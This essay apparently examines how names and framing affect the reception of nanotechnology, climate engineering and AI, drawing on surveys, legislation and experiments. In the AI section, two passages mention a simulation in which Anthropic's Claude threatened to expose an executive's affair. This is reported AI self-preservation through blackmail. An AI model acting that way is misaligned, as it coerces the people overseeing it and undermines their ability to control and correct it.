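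Lovy was probably right. Mark Modzelewski led the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group that had backed the bill. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither the "legitimate scientific community" nor Congress wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". (Drexler co-founded the institute, but it was quoting a news column.) Modzelewski ridiculed the idea of a plot, but according to The New Atlantis, another Alliance official had already admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study.

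Ordinary bargaining between the House and Senate may also have contributed. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported that the House bill ordered studies of manufacturing and safety, while the Senate bill set up two research centres instead. The final law contained both studies and both centres. Bargaining could explain a shorter study, but not easily why the drafters replaced an open question with one that chemists had already answered.

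The law only partly fits the argument about reputation. Congress ordered a study of whether self-replicating machines needed safety standards, but declined to ask directly whether anyone could build them. If the drafters had only wanted to keep frightening images out of nanotechnology, they would have deleted the self-replicating machines too. The change did more to deny Drexler's research programme official recognition than to hide the danger. Mainstream research lost nothing, since the law authorized about $3.7 billion for the four years from 2005.

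### The Royal Society's report

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology in June 2003, soon after the headlines about the Prince. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, appeared in July 2004. In Physics World, a member of its working group recalled "banner headlines" about nanorobots and presented the report as common sense.

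The working group discussed self-replicating robots in an annex and found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that they were possible. It therefore separated the field from nanobots, as Smalley had. It still recommended that regulators treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, even if they had already approved it in a larger form, and that industry avoid releasing nanoparticles into the environment until researchers knew more about their effects. The report thus accepted much of the ETC Group's argument about particles, although it rejected a moratorium. Setting the robots aside may even have made the risks from nanoparticles easier to discuss.

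### What the public thought

The working group also commissioned a survey of about 1,000 people in Great Britain, conducted in January 2004, about nine months after the grey goo headlines. Only 29% had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could define it in some way. Of those who could define it, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse. They numbered fewer than 200, but widespread alarm would have shown up even in a sample of that size.

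American opinion was similar. The 2004 telephone survey in which Cobb tested his frames found that more than 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, in *Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (2004), report that 40% expected more benefits than risks and 22% the reverse. Respondents most often chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, not runaway robots, as the most important danger to avoid.

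Both were single surveys, so they can't show whether opinion had changed. Eurobarometer gives a better indication because it asked about nanotechnology in autumn 2002, just before *Prey*, and again in late 2005. The share of Europeans who expected it to improve life rose from 29% to 40%, while the share who expected it to make life worse stayed at about 5 or 6%. "Don't know" answers fell from about half to 42%. Most people who formed an opinion in those years formed a favourable one, despite the novel, the campaign and the headlines.

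The name shows no sign of lasting damage either. Ineichen, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp (2017), in *Image of Synthetic Biology and Nanotechnology*, asked 1,474 students in Zurich to choose words they associated with four technologies, without giving them definitions. The students chose positive words for "nanotechnology" more often than for any of the others, and "risky" less often than for agricultural or synthetic biology. When they read specific examples, though, they rated nanotechnology's potential harm as high. Fewer than one in ten invited students took part, and most participants studied science or engineering, so they were probably friendlier to technology than the general public.

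The image of grey goo clearly alarmed scientists, industry and officials more than the public, though these surveys can't rule out that it frightened some people or that a longer campaign would have frightened more. Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, said the government was determined to prevent a media scare like the one over GM food, but the surveys did not find the public reaction he expected.

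### Which research became respectable

Experts still considered Drexler's question despite the final wording of the American law. The committee behind the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) quickly concluded that self-assembly was feasible, then chose to examine molecular manufacturing as well. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might be, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organization, that leaders of the field in Washington had pressed first to prevent the study and then for a negative conclusion. This is one party's account, given eight years later, and if the pressure existed, the committee resisted much of it.

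Still, molecular manufacturing remained marginal while the rest of nanotechnology received billions. Many chemists thought it wouldn't work, which could by itself explain much of this. But Smalley and the NanoBusiness Alliance both gave reasons beyond chemistry, and the Alliance worked to keep the subject out of an official study that might have settled some of the doubts. A vivid name for a remote danger can therefore affect which research is respectable, even when public opinion barely changes. Testing a name for an AI danger only on voters would miss this effect, because the researchers and officials whose field the name seems to threaten may be the most likely to react.

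Drexler came to regret the name "grey goo". In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing didn't require self-replicating machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway one. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from what people might deliberately do with the technology, such as making new weapons. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits in 1986 without the risks, but suggested that a less catchy term, "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", would have attracted less attention. That term would have made it clear that somebody would have to build such machines on purpose. He also wished he had described a desktop factory from the start, a machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

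## The names of climate engineering and their part in policy

Drexler had to find a new word after he lost "nanotechnology" to other scientists. Many climate engineering researchers had the opposite problem, because they wanted to drop the word "geoengineering" but it stuck. Since 2006, they and government advisory bodies have suggested at least five replacements. Over the same period, the technology became a political issue, and legislators in most American states proposed to ban it. We can therefore compare the names experts chose with the words used in the law.

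### From a joke title to plain English

In 1977 the physicist Cesare Marchetti used "geoengineering" in the title of a paper about storing carbon dioxide in the deep ocean. The word came to mean reflecting sunlight only later. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Geoengineering is No Longer a Useful Term* (2026) points out that few people would call ocean storage geoengineering today.

The most widely quoted definition of "geoengineering" comes from a 2009 Royal Society report, which described it as "deliberate large-scale manipulation of the planetary environment" to counteract climate change. The definition covered both removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight. Irvine and Turner note in *What's in a Name?* that both ideas were little known at the time, lay outside mainstream climate policy, and raised hard questions about who should control them.

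Researchers already had a separate name for the second idea, "solar radiation management", which began as a joke. It was the title of a 2006 workshop at a NASA research centre, and the climate scientist Ken Caldeira recalled in 2016 that it was chosen "with the intent of sounding as bureaucratic as possible". NASA officials were wary of controversy over "geoengineering", and a dull title might help get the meeting approved. Researchers later used the name in earnest. Caldeira is unusually frank about why the name was chosen, but his account doesn't show that NASA would have objected to a plainer title, and the name was meant for a few officials, not the public.

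In 2011 a task force of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, used "climate remediation", which Nerlich and Jaspal mention in *Metaphors we die by?* as a new name for geoengineering. The name never became common. Remediation usually means cleaning up polluted land or water, so the name presents the technology as a repair of damage from past emissions. Irvine and Turner object that a similar name, "climate repair", implies a good outcome and may hide difficult trade-offs, and their objection also applies to "climate remediation".

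Four years later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences chose "climate intervention" because it thought "engineering" implied more precision and control than anyone would have over the climate. It avoided "management" for much the same reason and used the term "albedo modification" (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects). The committee also published separate volumes on carbon removal and sunlight reflection. The name did not last even at the Academies, whose next major report, in 2021, recommended research on "solar geoengineering".

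"Solar radiation modification" was more successful because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, adopted it in a 2018 report. The new name kept the acronym SRM but no longer implied that anyone could manage the sun's radiation. The IPCC also stopped using "geoengineering" in that report. According to the report's glossary, quoted in C2G's *Emerging Technologies Terminology*, the IPCC considered carbon removal and SRM separately, so it did not need a word for both.

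Turner's *Choosing the right words for geoengineering* describes how C2G, an initiative on the governance of these technologies, consulted about two dozen academics, campaigners, journalists and others. They tended to find "solar radiation management" hard to understand and potentially misleading, and thought the associations of "geoengineering" were quite helpful when the subject was reflecting sunlight. C2G therefore settled on "solar geoengineering". When the IPCC chose a different term, C2G adopted it, evidently giving more weight to an authoritative body's decision than to its own consultation.

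Irvine and Turner proposed "sunlight reflection methods" in 2024 for SRM360, a non-profit that publishes information on the subject. They thought the public would not know what "solar radiation modification" meant and might misunderstand "radiation". Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University had switched to the plainer name a few years earlier, partly because it let him keep the familiar acronym SRM. But Josh Horton of Harvard feared more confusion, since SRM now stood for three phrases, and Oliver Morton of *The Economist* compared changing the name to using an alias. Cynthia Scharf, who otherwise liked the name, said it did not make clear that people would be cooling the planet deliberately.

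### Carbon removal leaves the umbrella

The argument against "geoengineering" as an umbrella term is that it covers two approaches that would work very differently. Removing carbon dioxide acts on the cause of warming, and a country can do much of it on its own land, for example by planting forests. Reflecting sunlight could cool the whole planet quickly, but the carbon dioxide would remain, and so would ocean acidification. If governments suddenly stopped reflecting sunlight, the suppressed warming would return within years.

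Using the word "geoengineering" for both carbon removal and sunlight reflection can mislead people about simple facts. In 2024 a BBC article about reflecting sunlight described geoengineering as "already a multi-billion-dollar industry". Irvine and Turner point out that this was true only of carbon removal. They knew of two companies working on sunlight reflection, with a combined investment of a few tens of millions of dollars.

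The definition is also vague about scale and depends heavily on intention. Planting one tree changes the climate by an immeasurably small amount, and nobody has set how many trees it takes to count as geoengineering. A power station in Missouri emitted about 44,000 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2023, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. The gas forms particles that reflect sunlight, yet nobody calls the power station geoengineering, because its purpose isn't to cool the Earth.

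Some of the people Turner consulted still wanted a common term, arguing that all these technologies mark a major change in humanity's relationship with the planet. Advocates of carbon removal had a practical reason to disagree. C2G reports a belief among them that governments and organizations would avoid the subject if it was called geoengineering, but might discuss it as a form of "mitigation", the usual word for cutting emissions. The IPCC's 2018 report classified carbon removal as a special type of mitigation, and most people have since stopped calling it geoengineering.

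That looks like the field's most successful change of name, but other events may have prompted it. Over the same years, climate scientists concluded that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require a great deal of carbon removal, and companies began to sell it. Renaissance Philanthropy suggests that carbon removal lost the label because it had become respectable. The new classification probably made it easier for cautious officials to take part, but they also had a much stronger reason to do so than before.

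### The proposal at the UN Environment Assembly

The umbrella term may have done the most damage in March 2019, when Switzerland and about ten other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi to commission an assessment of geoengineering technologies and how the world might govern them. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal, and Switzerland withdrew it when the delegates could not agree.

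Irvine and Turner suggest that the proposal may have failed because it bundled carbon removal with the much more controversial SRM. A government that wanted to expand carbon removal might fear that an assessment written with reflective particles in mind would lead to restrictions on carbon removal as well. The United States and Saudi Arabia both had oil industries with an interest in capturing carbon.

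But the delegates also disagreed about matters unrelated to the name. The United States held that the IPCC, which was already preparing its next full assessment, was the proper body for the job. European and some other delegations wanted the text to endorse precaution, and the American delegation resisted. Oil producers may have been unwilling to let another UN body take up a subject that could lead to new rules.

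Switzerland tried again in 2024 with a draft that covered only solar radiation modification, but this also failed. African countries and several others wanted the Assembly to lean toward an agreement not to use the technology at all, which other governments would not accept. Separating the two technologies, under the name the IPCC had chosen, was therefore not enough to get even a modest study approved. Bundling may still have contributed to the first failure, since positions had shifted in the five years between the two attempts.

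### What the state bans prohibit

Tennessee passed the first state ban on geoengineering in April 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in June 2025. No other state had passed one by the summer of 2026. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* gives 37 states as of 27 July 2026, and its tracker includes bills that would only require disclosure. In the 2026 session, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills and passed one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. The bill that passed was presumably Louisiana's amendment to its existing ban.

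Tennessee's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024), Florida's *Chapter 2025-157* (2025) and Louisiana's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), which amended that state's 2025 ban, prohibit releasing chemicals, other substances or apparatus into the air for certain purposes.

| Law | Prohibited purpose is to affect | Where "geoengineering" appears | Notable provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2024 | Temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight | Preamble only | Sets no penalty of its own |
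| Florida, 2025 | Temperature, weather, climate or the intensity of sunlight | Heading and penalty clause, beside "weather modification" | A felony, with fines of up to $100,000; airports must report suitably equipped aircraft every month |
| Louisiana, 2025, amended 2026 | The same as Florida | Not in the prohibition | The amendment adds "the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine" as a prohibited method |

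All three laws also cover cloud seeding because they include the word "weather". In cloud seeding, operators release silver iodide or a similar substance into a cloud to produce rain or snow. Specialists don't usually count this as geoengineering because, according to C2G, its effects are local and short-lived. Hester and Segall note that nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on cloud seeding in 2024. Five of the states with proposed or enacted bans have their own cloud seeding programmes. One is Wyoming, where a 2026 bill against geoengineering exempted authorized cloud seeding.

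In Florida, the term "geoengineering" came to cover more than it did in the Royal Society's usage. Legislative analysts listed cloud seeding and SRM as examples of geoengineering, according to ClickOrlando's *Florida weather control ban takes effect this week. Here's what that means* (2025). The Daily Climate's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments* reports that the bill's sponsor, Ileana Garcia, also mentioned rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide.

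Legislators had some grounds for grouping weather modification with geoengineering. Nerlich and Jaspal trace some of geoengineering's roots to earlier attempts to control the weather, including military ones. Representative Kimberly Landry Coates, whose remarks appear in Axios' *Louisiana among at least 12 states seeking "chemtrail" ban* (2025), complained that Louisiana's citizens had never consented to what was happening overhead. That objection applies equally whether substances are released to bring rain to one valley or to cool the planet.

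Because the prohibitions describe an act and its purpose, renaming a project cannot exempt it. A company that releases reflective particles over Tennessee to dim the sun breaks the law whether it calls this geoengineering, climate intervention or sunlight reflection. Legislators could write an AI law the same way, by regulating systems that have a capability the law specifies instead of relying on a label that developers could drop.

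### "Chemtrails"

Many supporters of the bans believe that the white trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", containing chemicals that a government or a secret group is deliberately spraying. The trails are mostly ice formed from the water vapour in engine exhaust. C2G notes that believers have adopted "geoengineering" as their word for the supposed spraying and use it as a hashtag to organize.

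The belief influenced the laws directly. Tennessee's bill was officially about geoengineering experiments, but its sponsors said in private that they meant to stop chemtrails, according to State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* (2024). Supporters cited a White House report on solar geoengineering as evidence that somebody was planning to control the climate, although the report stated that the government had no plans for a comprehensive research programme on "solar radiation modification". The IPCC's careful term therefore did not reassure people who were already suspicious.

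Louisiana's amendment comes closest to writing the belief into law, since burning jet fuel produces the trails. It became law on 1 June 2026 without the governor's signature. It doesn't ban ordinary flights, because airlines burn fuel to move passengers, not for the "express purpose" of changing the weather.

In *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*, Holly Jean Buck and colleagues surveyed about 3,070 Americans to measure how common such beliefs are. 20% thought it somewhat or completely true that the government had a secret programme to spray harmful chemicals from aircraft, and 39% were unsure. 21% thought it true that the government had a programme to spray chemicals to counteract global warming, and 50% were unsure. No such programme exists, but only 30% rejected the claim.

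Neither question contained the word "geoengineering", so the belief doesn't seem to depend on hearing it. The belief also predates the laws. In a 2010 survey in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, 2.6% of people called the chemtrail claim completely true and 14% partly true. By 2016, 9% of Americans called it completely true and between 19 and 29% somewhat true. Buck and colleagues' figures, about 10% for each answer, are no higher. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a surge in belief that could explain why the bans began in 2024.

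Organized campaigning more likely explains the timing. Hester and Segall report that groups opposed to vaccination coordinated the campaigns for state bans. *We're not playing that game*, in The Blaze, reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, endorsed the bans in 2025 and described the practice they targeted as "geoengineering our climate". In February 2026 a conservative group launched a campaign called The GeoFight, which is preparing to sue companies that want to reflect sunlight. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes it as led by lawyers with hundreds of thousands of podcast and social media followers.

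Buck and colleagues call these beliefs "para-environmental" and argue against treating them purely as misinformation. They say the factual claims are unfounded, but the underlying concerns about chemicals, powerful companies and weak regulation are familiar from the environmental movement. If they are right, a technical correction or a more technical name does not address the main grievance and may look like another attempt at manipulation. However, this interpretation is based on interviews and focus groups, and in the survey, people who held the beliefs did not identify more strongly as environmentalists than others did.

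The laws may now be reinforcing the belief. One member of a focus group in West Virginia cited Tennessee's decision to stop "weather modification spraying" as proof that the spraying had been real. One remark isn't enough to tell how many people reason this way, but the inference is natural, since legislators don't usually ban things that nobody does. But Florida passed its ban even though Hester and Segall could find no case of the banned activity in the state.

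### What the new names achieved

The newer terms spread mainly among experts and officials, and even among them they did not replace the old one. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, uses both "geoengineering" and "climate intervention" in its subtitle. SRM360 prefers "sunlight reflection methods" but puts "solar geoengineering" in the title of its map of state bans, presumably because readers will search for that term.

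Legislators also adopted the newer terms, but added them to the list of things to prohibit. A bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) would have banned geoengineering "including but not limited to solar radiation modification". New Hampshire's House of Representatives rejected a bill that named solar radiation modification, geoengineering and cloud seeding together, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1618 (2026)* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2656*, titled the "Clean Skies Act", used only older terms, "geoengineering, weather modification, or cloud seeding". Headlines about the laws in Tennessee and Louisiana often used "chemtrail", a word that appears in neither prohibition.

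Opponents of the bans have not settled on a clear umbrella term either. The Federation of American Scientists uses "climate interventions" and, more recently, "climate stabilization", but it gives both cloud seeding and SRM as examples of a climate intervention. Hester and Segall criticize many of the state bills for failing to distinguish between the two. Renaissance Philanthropy would keep cloud seeding separate as "weather modification", so even advocates of a new vocabulary disagree about what it should cover.

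The plainer names may well be easier to understand, as Irvine and Turner argue for "sunlight reflection methods". The older name, "solar geoengineering", also causes misunderstanding. When Buck and colleagues gave people a short description of it and asked what first came to mind, 3.6% mentioned solar panels or solar power, nearly three times as many as mentioned chemtrails. But nothing in the history of the bans suggests that a clearer name changed a vote. No one can know how Tennessee's legislators would have voted if scientists had never used the word "geoengineering", but the sponsors said they were worried about spraying, which every name for the technology would eventually have to describe.

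A local law in Alaska suggests that what a community knows beforehand matters more than the name. In the summer of 2026 a company called Rainmaker tested cloud seeding at Homer, on the Kenai Peninsula, which surprised residents and local officials. On 20 October the borough's assembly responded by requiring permits. Anyone who wants to modify the weather there must disclose the plan and get permission, or face a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) praises this as a new "climate intervention regulation". Its author, Craig Segall, helped to write the model permit law that he and Hester recommend, so he is not a neutral judge. The rule uses the phrase "weather modification", one of the least popular in the debate, and the assembly still chose permits over a ban.

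## Experiments on the words used for AI systems and AI risk

AI is a stricter test of whether names affect acceptance than climate engineering is, because far more people already know something about it. More than 90% of Americans have heard of AI, according to *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). However, the earliest experiments date from before chatbots were common.

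### "Computer program", "algorithm" and "AI"

Journalists, officials and researchers use many names for software that makes or supports decisions. In two online experiments, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether the choice of name matters. Their paper, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, was published months before the release of ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms with no further information and rated what it referred to on six properties.

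The term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed, 18% in how capable, 14% in how controllable, 14% in how human-like and 11% in how complex. "Artificial intelligence" seemed less familiar, less controllable and more human-like than "computer program". But the term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the technology could do 13 tasks better than a person, such as evaluating X-rays or predicting the weather. On these judgments, no term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have led people to treat every term as "not a human".

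In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about an employee named Chris. A system either assigned Chris to check part of a machine or evaluated Chris's performance from recordings of customer calls. Each text used one of six terms for the system or replaced it with a human manager. People considered an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it more. "Computer program" did not differ significantly from "artificial intelligence" on either question. The term had no effect on a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which asked, for example, whether the procedure was free of bias.

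The task affected fairness ratings more than the term did. Average ratings across the terms ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 out of seven for evaluating Chris and from 5.56 to 5.91 for assigning him work. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for the first task and the worst for the second, so the experiment gives no general ranking of names. Each combination of term and task had only about 44 people, so chance alone would produce a noticeable gap between the highest and lowest of six averages. The terms also aren't all synonyms, since "sophisticated" is praise and "robot" suggests a body.

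An early survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, suggests that a name can change what people think a technology covers without changing what they want done about it. Respondents saw one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and chose which of ten applications used it. The term significantly affected the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search and industrial robots. Respondents also said how much they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" needed careful management. Average agreement differed by less than 0.1 points on a scale four points wide, which was not significant (p = 0.146). Because 82% agreed, there was little room for a name to raise support, though one could have lowered it.

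### Writing about AI as if it were human

Many critics object to phrases such as "the model thinks". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that in policy, such language can blur responsibility by suggesting that AI systems act independently of the people who build and use them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such anthropomorphic language changes readers' views.

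Between January and May 2026, 900 people in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Some people read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others read about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. In the human-like version, they used verbs associated with people and presented the system as acting by itself. In the plain version, they used more mechanical verbs or presented the system as a tool. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

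A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. One described a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues chose alarming articles because work by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that stressing risks can change how people see AI.

The table shows the average change between the two questionnaires, in points on a five-point scale.

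| Opinion | Language models, human-like | Language models, plain | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, plain | Dangers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Testing can make AI safe | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

Human-like language made almost no difference. When the researchers combined the two kinds of system, the gap between the versions was about 0.03 points on each of these three opinions. They measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor,

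$$BF_{01}=\frac{p(\text{data}\mid H_0)}{p(\text{data}\mid H_1)}$$

where $H_0$ is the hypothesis that the language has no effect and $H_1$ that it has some effect. A value of 7 means that the results are seven times as likely if there is no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence for a null result. Of 13 outcomes, 12 had values between 3.8 and 9.2, which by convention is moderate evidence of no effect. The other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

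These values depend on how large an effect $H_1$ predicts. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of about half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for this kind of research. Halving that figure gave generally similar results. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.1 points for the question on society, so the experiment could have missed a very small effect but probably not one of 0.2 points.

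The group that read about dangers makes the null result more informative. After a similar amount of reading, their answers to the same questions shifted clearly on AI's effect on society and on safety testing. The null result is therefore less likely to mean that people skimmed the articles, that their opinions of AI were too fixed to change in one session, or that the questions were too crude to register a change. But the shifts don't prove that the questions could have detected a subtle effect, because the alarming articles were a much stronger treatment than a change of verbs.

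The published analysis may understate the effect of the articles about dangers, because it compares their readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, and for some topics the two questionnaires used different questions. Agreement that humans may lose control fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme, for instance that people might be unable to turn advanced AI off. It fell least among people who had read about dangers, so the articles may have increased their concern relative to the other groups. The subject of the neutral articles also seems to have mattered, since agreement fell about twice as far among people who had read about recommendation systems as among those who had read about language models, whichever wording the articles used.

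The fall in confidence in testing could be a problem for advocates of testing before release, because warning about AI to win support for mandatory tests may also convince people that tests don't work. Those people might then prefer a pause, or conclude that nothing can be done. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policies, so the experiment can't show which is more likely.

The experiment gives little support to Brookings' worry about responsibility. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how much they were to blame for various harms, and human-like language didn't change the rankings. But Brookings is concerned with how people write and apply policy, and a vague phrase in a regulation could still cause trouble in court even if it doesn't affect ordinary readers. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it might have missed the effect of reading for years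 that models "think".

### Metaphors for AI

A metaphor goes further than a human-like verb because it invites people to compare AI to something they already know. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI. It argues that these analogies affect which problems reach the regulatory agenda and how courts approach a technology. For instance, comparing AI to a medicine would suggest testing it before sale, and comparing it to nuclear weapons would suggest a treaty.

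The largest study of the public's own metaphors was a survey rather than an experiment. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and analysed about 11,800 of the answers. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, including tools, friends, brains, gods and thieves. Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. People tended to trust AI more if they compared it to a god or a brain, and less if they compared it to a thief. The metaphors and the attitudes they implied accounted for 21% of the variation in trust.

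People who already distrust AI, perhaps because they think it copies artists' work, are more likely to compare it to a thief, so a campaigner wouldn't necessarily reduce trust by using that comparison.

### Hopeful and alarming messages

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested two stories common in technology news, "social progress" and "Pandora's box". In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a definition of AI that included the phrase "computers being able to think for themselves". Some also read a sentence about how AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read one about how it could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some read neither. Some people also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or murderous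 machines from films.

Support for AI, averaged across questions about developing, funding and banning it, was 2.59 out of four among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one, which warned about the end of humanity. The difference was significant but small, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either figure.

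The pictures made no overall difference either, but their effect depended on the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of virtual assistants and lowest (2.22) when the alarming one appeared with pictures of film villains. Matching words and pictures may reinforce each other. Still, these are the two most extreme of 16 combinations, so the gap between them probably exaggerates the effect.

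Longer messages with specific claims had more influence in an experiment on 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). Some participants read that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, others read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised participants' ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered them by 29.4.

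Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less, rising by 5.4 points after the negative text and falling by 4.2 after the positive one. Brodeur and colleagues say in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but that result was not significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.069). The rise after the negative text was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.027) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

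Support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling changed more, rising by 15.4 points after the positive text, which was about energy efficiency in buildings. People seem to have responded most to the policy that the text gave them a direct reason to favour. The positive text also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although chatbots have nothing to do with heating. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers categorize very different technologies together as "AI". A safety campaign about one kind of AI might therefore affect opinions of other kinds.

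Another worry about alarming messages is that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more. This is good evidence that one concern doesn't simply replace the other in people's minds, but it doesn't show whether legislators or newspapers, which have limited time and space, would neglect present harms.

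### Definitions of AI

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, looked for wording that would help people understand bias in AI. It ran a pilot survey, interviews, focus groups and three survey experiments with 7,867 adults. It published the results in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), but it ran the survey experiments from July 2022 to March 2023, so many participants answered before ChatGPT was released.

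In the pilot, 250 people read one of five definitions. Of the two that worked best, one described AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and the other added that AI has no human-like awareness or consciousness. Afterwards people were less inclined to see AI as conscious, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The pilot had no group without a definition, so answering the same questions twice may have caused some of the change. FrameWorks Institute also found that a definition alone did not teach people that AI can be biased, and that they needed an explanation of how biased data leads to biased results.

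FrameWorks Institute's test of the metaphor "echo" shows a similar pattern. One text explained that AI results echo society's biases. Another added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. Agreement that biased AI can cause harm was 1.75% higher among people who read the first text than among people who read nothing, but this difference was not significant. Among people who read the second text, agreement was 6.5% higher, a significant difference. The added claim about power may explain the larger difference, although FrameWorks Institute doesn't report a direct comparison of the two texts.

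The evidence is also selective. The researchers tested 32 texts on several outcomes, including support for regulation and willingness to vote for candidates who favour it. The four published graphs show only beliefs about AI, so readers can't tell whether any of the texts changed support for a policy.

In focus groups, people who had said that AI might "take over" seemed reassured to learn that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants to move the discussion from existential threats to present injustice. But whether AI is conscious and whether it can escape human control are separate questions. The model in the blackmail simulation didn't need to be conscious to make a threat. A definition that reassures people by treating these as the same question could improve their understanding of bias while making them less informed about AI safety.

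FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners published in August, recommends repeating the definition often and avoiding metaphors that imply AI "thinks" or "decides" on its own. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that avoiding such metaphors will have little immediate effect on readers' beliefs, though it may make the writing more accurate.

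### Do new facts matter more than new words?

The table compares the main results. The last column gives each difference as a share of the full width of its scale. This measure is only a rough guide because some opinions vary more than others.

| Study | What changed | Sample | Outcome | Difference | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" | 2,000 | Agreement that it needs careful management | Up to 0.09 (not significant) | 2% |
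| Langer and colleagues | Six names for a system | 622, including those who read about a human manager | Fairness of evaluating an employee | 1.05 between highest and lowest | 18% |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain language | 718 | View of AI's effect on society | About 0.03 (evidence of no effect) | Under 1% |
| Hou and colleagues | Articles on dangers, before and after reading | 97 | View of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | 10% |
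| Bingaman and colleagues | Hopeful or alarming sentence | 1,936 across all groups | Support for AI | 0.18 | 5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative environmental text or none | 2,142 across all groups | View of AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | 15% |
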